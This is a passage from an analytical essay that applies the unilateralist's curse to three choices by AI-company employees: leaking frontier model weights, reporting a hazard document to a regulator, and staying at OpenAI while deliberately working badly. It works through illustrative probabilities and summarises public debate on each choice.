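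The public argument over open-weight models shows wide disagreement about the true value. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies urged Washington not to restrict such models, and that Anthropic was the most prominent company not to join. Even Anthropic's chief executive called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and the dispute is mostly about models that do have them. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers the public evidence incomplete on whether today's models are that dangerous. It cites work by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the answer depends on how close a model is to the frontier in dangerous capabilities. The engineer's model is at the frontier, so the record of weaker models that companies released on purpose offers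 her little reassurance.

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones. Its reasons for tolerating open weights depend on that gap, so they are mostly reasons against leaking a frontier model's weights. The post predicts that developers with closed models will use the six months to warn people and prepare, and that the first small attacks by criminals with open models will frighten governments into acting before anything much worse happens. A leak would remove the gap and could skip the small attacks. This weakens the argument an employee might make that a leak would do little harm because the public will have something similar in six months anyway.

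Both sides, Anthropic and the companies whose letter Microsoft (2026) put online, agree that a developer can't take back weights once they are out. One person's act is therefore enough to settle the outcome.

The assumption of shared values is the one most likely to fail. *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes the appeal of open models as the difference between being "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". An employee who cares about that difference above all could, like the believer in open release described earlier, publish without making a mistake by their own standards.

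The 0.4% is the chance that somebody acts when publication is harmful. It isn't the engineer's own chance of being wrong, because she doesn't know whether publication is harmful. Suppose that 99 in every hundred such opportunities are worth −3 and one is worth +1. With all four steps in place, somebody would take nearly every good opportunity and very few of the bad ones, but bad ones are so much more common that 28% of the leaks would be harmful (author's own illustration). If 1,000 people could act with independent errors and no personal consequences, 99% of the leaks would be harmful.

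Even a 0.4% chance may be too high for a harm this large. If the typical error in judging a leak were equivalent to 1,000 lives, a leak worth −3 would be equivalent to losing 3,000 lives, and a 0.4% chance of it would mean an expected loss of 12 lives. If the company finished a new model every month and staff judged each one afresh, the chance of at least one harmful leak in a year would be nearly 5% (author's own illustrations). The company would be right to keep tightening access at that level of risk.

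The unilateralist's curse fits this decision well because a single act is enough and can't be undone. An engineer who shares her colleagues' values should act only if her estimate is far above zero. The thresholds worked out earlier were 2.2 for 50 people and 3.2 for 1,000, so hers would lie somewhere between.

### Giving a document to a regulator

Suppose a colleague of the engineer finds a document suggesting that the company has hidden a hazard in a model already in use. She considers giving the document to a regulator that can investigate and, if necessary, order the company to withdraw the model. Hundreds of people may have seen the same document, so judged only by the number of people who could act, reporting it looks at least as exposed to the curse as leaking weights.

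But a harmful order follows only if the regulator also makes a mistake, so the risk can't exceed the regulator's own chance of error, as in the earlier example of an agency asked to halt a training run. If withdrawing the model had a true value of −3, a regulator whose errors are as large as the staff's would wrongly order the withdrawal in only about one in 740 cases.

A regulator can also do better than the staff, because it can demand other records and question the people involved. But if it reads only the document, and the document is misleading, it may well make the same mistake as the employee who sent it.

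Reporting a hazard also requires an easier judgment than publishing weights. The employee mainly has to judge whether the document means what it seems to mean, rather than forecast years of consequences. Whistleblower laws usually require about that much. Wilson and colleagues list "reasonable cause to believe that the allegations are true" as a typical condition. She doesn't have to be right or work out whether a withdrawal would be good for the world.

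LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that some American statutes protect only people who report violations of federal law to the proper authorities. An employee under such a statute has to be right about the law as well as the facts, and most engineers are badly placed to judge the law.

The greater danger with this decision is probably that nobody reports. LawAI notes that employees often see wrongdoing well before the public or the government does, and that fear of retaliation can keep them quiet. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* adds that many potentially catastrophic risks could appear inside a company long before it releases a model, when outsiders are unlikely to notice them. The next table gives the chance that at least one of five people who know about a suspected hazard reports it and the regulator then acts. The author's own calculations assume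 that the regulator's errors are independent of theirs and equally large.

| Personal cost of reporting | Withdrawal would do good (+1) | Withdrawal would do harm (−1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 9% |
| 1 | 82% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 49% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 9% | under 0.01% |

Lowering the personal loss from 2 to 1 raises the chance of a good order by 33 percentage points and the chance of a harmful one by less than two. This is a strong argument for protecting people who report to a regulator. It wouldn't apply to people who publish weights, because nobody would check their judgment.

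False alarms still take up a regulator's time and may force the company to delay useful work. This is the milder form of the curse that Bostrom and colleagues expect when others can undo a mistake, and it gets worse as more people can report. If 1,000 employees each judged the evidence independently and the true value of a withdrawal were −1, about 159 of them would favour reporting (author's own calculation). Most of those reports would concern the same document, so the regulator could deal with them together, but a small office could still struggle with a steady flow of weak cases from several companies.

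The full curse can also return in other ways, most seriously when the document itself is dangerous to spread. Suppose it proves the hazard by including the model's working instructions for a weapon. Handing it over then does some expected harm whatever the regulator decides, because somebody could steal or mishandle the regulator's copy. Disclosure itself becomes the disputed act, which is the case Bostrom and colleagues warn about, and every employee with the document can again do the harm alone. If a public copy would have a value of −10 and the regulator had a 3% chance of losing control of it, handing it over would do 0.3 units of expected harm before anybody had read it (author's own illustration). The employee can avoid most of that harm by describing the hazard without the dangerous details and letting the regulator decide how to examine the rest.

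Transformer reports a related fear among executives, that staff will release trade secrets "under the guise of whistleblowing". Disclosing to a regulator that keeps the document confidential addresses much of this concern, unlike giving it to a newspaper that prints it.

The curse can also arise among regulators instead of staff. If three agencies could each order a withdrawal worth −1, and an employee sent the document to all of them, the chance of at least one wrongful order would be 40%, up from 16% for one agency (author's own calculation). An employee who goes to a second regulator because the first disagreed with her raises the risk in the same way, although she may have good reason to do so if the first never looked at the evidence.

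The curse is weak when an employee gives an ordinary document to a competent regulator, mainly because her report alone doesn't settle the outcome, as the curse assumes it would. She can report with much less confidence than she would need to publish weights, as long as the document is safe to hand over.

### Staying at OpenAI and working badly

The third decision comes from a real debate. After Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, OpenAI made a deal with the US Department of War. Some people wrote that OpenAI's employees now had a duty to quit. *OpenAI employees*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, instead asked them to stay but stop doing good work.

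The post first accuses OpenAI's leaders of pretending that their contract won the terms Anthropic wanted. By its account, Anthropic wanted a human involved in the use of autonomous weapons, while OpenAI's contract requires human oversight only as far as the law does, and the government can declare whatever it wants to do legal. The post says customers can't change the company's course by canceling subscriptions, because most of OpenAI's money comes from investors who hope AI will replace employees. It argues that staff have more power than customers and little to lose, since anyone OpenAI fires could easily find another job in the industry.

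The replies were mostly hostile, and many didn't address whether the deal was bad. Several readers objected to the dishonesty. One argued that every agreement contains an unwritten clause that neither side is secretly trying to harm the other, and that colleagues rely on it every day. Another thought staying in a job to sabotage it should require even stronger justification than taking a job intending to do it badly, because someone who turns on an employer they joined in good faith gives everyone else they deal with reason to fear the same treatment.

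Defenders of the post answered that employees agree to do certain work for pay, and don't promise to serve every aim of the chief executive. They also argued that OpenAI broke the agreement first, because people had joined what was supposed to be a philanthropic project to benefit humanity. One critic accepted that this point was legitimate, but thought anybody proposing sabotage had to set out such evidence in detail, and the post hadn't.

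Some readers distinguished lying from working to rule, which means doing exactly what a contract requires and no more. Workers in ordinary disputes often do this openly to press a demand. One commenter thought working to rule was probably justified against an evil employer, but that going further was dubious in this case. The distinction matters because an employer who knows that staff are working to rule can negotiate with them, or at least plan around them.

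Quitting was the alternative that critics mentioned most. They pointed out that employment is at will and that people at frontier companies usually have savings and other offers. An older post, *Do you work at an AI lab?*, had asked staff at several companies to quit. One reply warned that a replacement would probably be almost as good at making AI more capable and care far less about the risks, so humanity might be better off if worried employees stayed until enough of them could demand a pause together. Others suggested a strike or a union. Users of another forum had the same disagreement about OpenAI in February. In *OpenAI from Non-profit to deal with the U.S. Department of War* (2026), one commenter called working there "close to indefensible", and another replied that the case for a good safety team at a company that might build superintelligence remained very strong.

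### Why the curse hardly applies to bad work

Nearly everyone at OpenAI could work badly without permission, so N is very large. But one person's bad work barely affects the company's speed, so the large N is less alarming than it would be if the outcome depended on the single most enthusiastic person. If all 10,473 employees in the LinkedIn count contributed equally and one did half as much as before, a year's work would take about 25 minutes longer (author's own illustration).

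The effect of bad work depends on how many people do it, and in a large group that number depends more on typical judgments than on extreme ones. Suppose the true value of bad work is −1 for each person who does it. With independent errors, about 1,660 of the 10,473 staff would wrongly favour it, and that number would rarely vary by more than about 80 (author's own calculation). Doubling the staff would double the number in favour but leave the share at 16%. With the weights, by contrast, adding people pushed the chance of the whole harm towards 100%.

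Far more people could still make the same error, and a majority vote wouldn't correct it. The deal dominated the news for days, and many employees probably formed their opinion of it from the same few posts.

One reply predicted that some people would stop doing good work and others wouldn't, which would make OpenAI's systems less safe without slowing their development. This comes close to a case where the curse does apply. The commenter gave no model, but a simple one supports the worry. Suppose a tenth of the staff halve their effort. Total output falls by 5%, which adds about 19 days to a year's work. If a safety measure works only when ten people do their part properly, the chance that at least one of them is among those who cut back is 65% (author's own illustrations). The safety measure suffers more because it depends on its least careful contributor, whereas the company's speed depends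 on everybody's average effort. This resembles the version of the curse where any one person can spoil a joint project.

The result would be very different if any one of the ten could catch a fault alone. A fault would then get through only if all ten stopped, which is practically impossible at a participation rate of one in ten. Real safety work presumably includes both kinds of measure, and outsiders can't tell in what proportion, so the commenter's prediction is plausible but not certain.

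Another group of replies concerned OpenAI's rivals. One reader feared that bad work at OpenAI would hand the lead to Google DeepMind or xAI, which the reader trusted no more, and thought that spoiling alignment research would be among the worst things anyone could do. Another answered that the worse the leading labs work, the better, because the race would take longer without two of its three fastest competitors. Both readers wanted to avoid a disaster, but they disagreed about whether bad work would make one more or less likely. At least one of them is wrong about the facts, and the true value of the act could be positive or negative.

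People inside OpenAI also disputed the facts about the contract. That same week, Boaz Barak, a researcher there, gave his own opinion in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026). He would have preferred that OpenAI not work on weapons or spying at all, and he counts harm to democracy among the most important risks of AI. But he welcomed the contract's explicit rule against domestic mass surveillance, and wrote that the contract prohibits using the models to direct lethal autonomous weapons. He thought it was too soon to declare victory, because success would depend on the safeguards OpenAI built and how well it could monitor the models' use.

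Barak and the post's author both fear mass surveillance, so their disagreement seems to be largely about what the contract would achieve. An employee who shared that fear had good reason to consider Barak's argument before acting, because if he is right, deliberately bad work could weaken the safeguards meant to prevent the abuse. But that is an ordinary reason to consult an informed colleague, and it would apply equally if only one person at OpenAI were able to do such work.

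The strongest objections don't depend on the curse either. An employee who knew for certain that the deal was harmful would have no error to correct, so Bostrom and colleagues' argument wouldn't apply to her. She would still be deceiving colleagues who trust her, and she could still quit or object openly. The letter on pacing AI development shows how staff can act in large numbers without deceiving anyone. Willison (2026) quotes a total of 1,324 signatories from frontier companies. Each extra signature made the request stronger, and a few mistaken signatories couldn't have forced the outcome on everyone else.

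The model fits this third decision poorly because no single employee's bad work is enough to bring about the result. The exception is an employee whose carelessness alone could defeat a safety measure, and for her the curse is one more reason to refuse. The table compares all three decisions with the model's assumptions.

| Assumption | Publishing weights | Reporting a hazard to a regulator | Staying and working badly |
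|---|---|---|---|
| Several people can act alone | Yes, perhaps 200 | Yes, often hundreds | Yes, nearly all staff |
| Errors are independent | Partly | Partly, and the regulator can gather its own evidence | Probably less than usual, after a week of shared news |
| People share values | Doubtful, since some prize openness for its own sake | Mostly, if the hazard is real | Partly, though much of the dispute was about facts |
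| One act is decisive | Yes, and nobody can undo it | No, unless the document itself is dangerous | No, except where one person can defeat a safety measure |
| People act whenever their own estimate is positive | Less often, because the penalties are severe | Less often, because many fear retaliation | More often, because the personal cost is low |
| Fit | Good | Weak | Poor |
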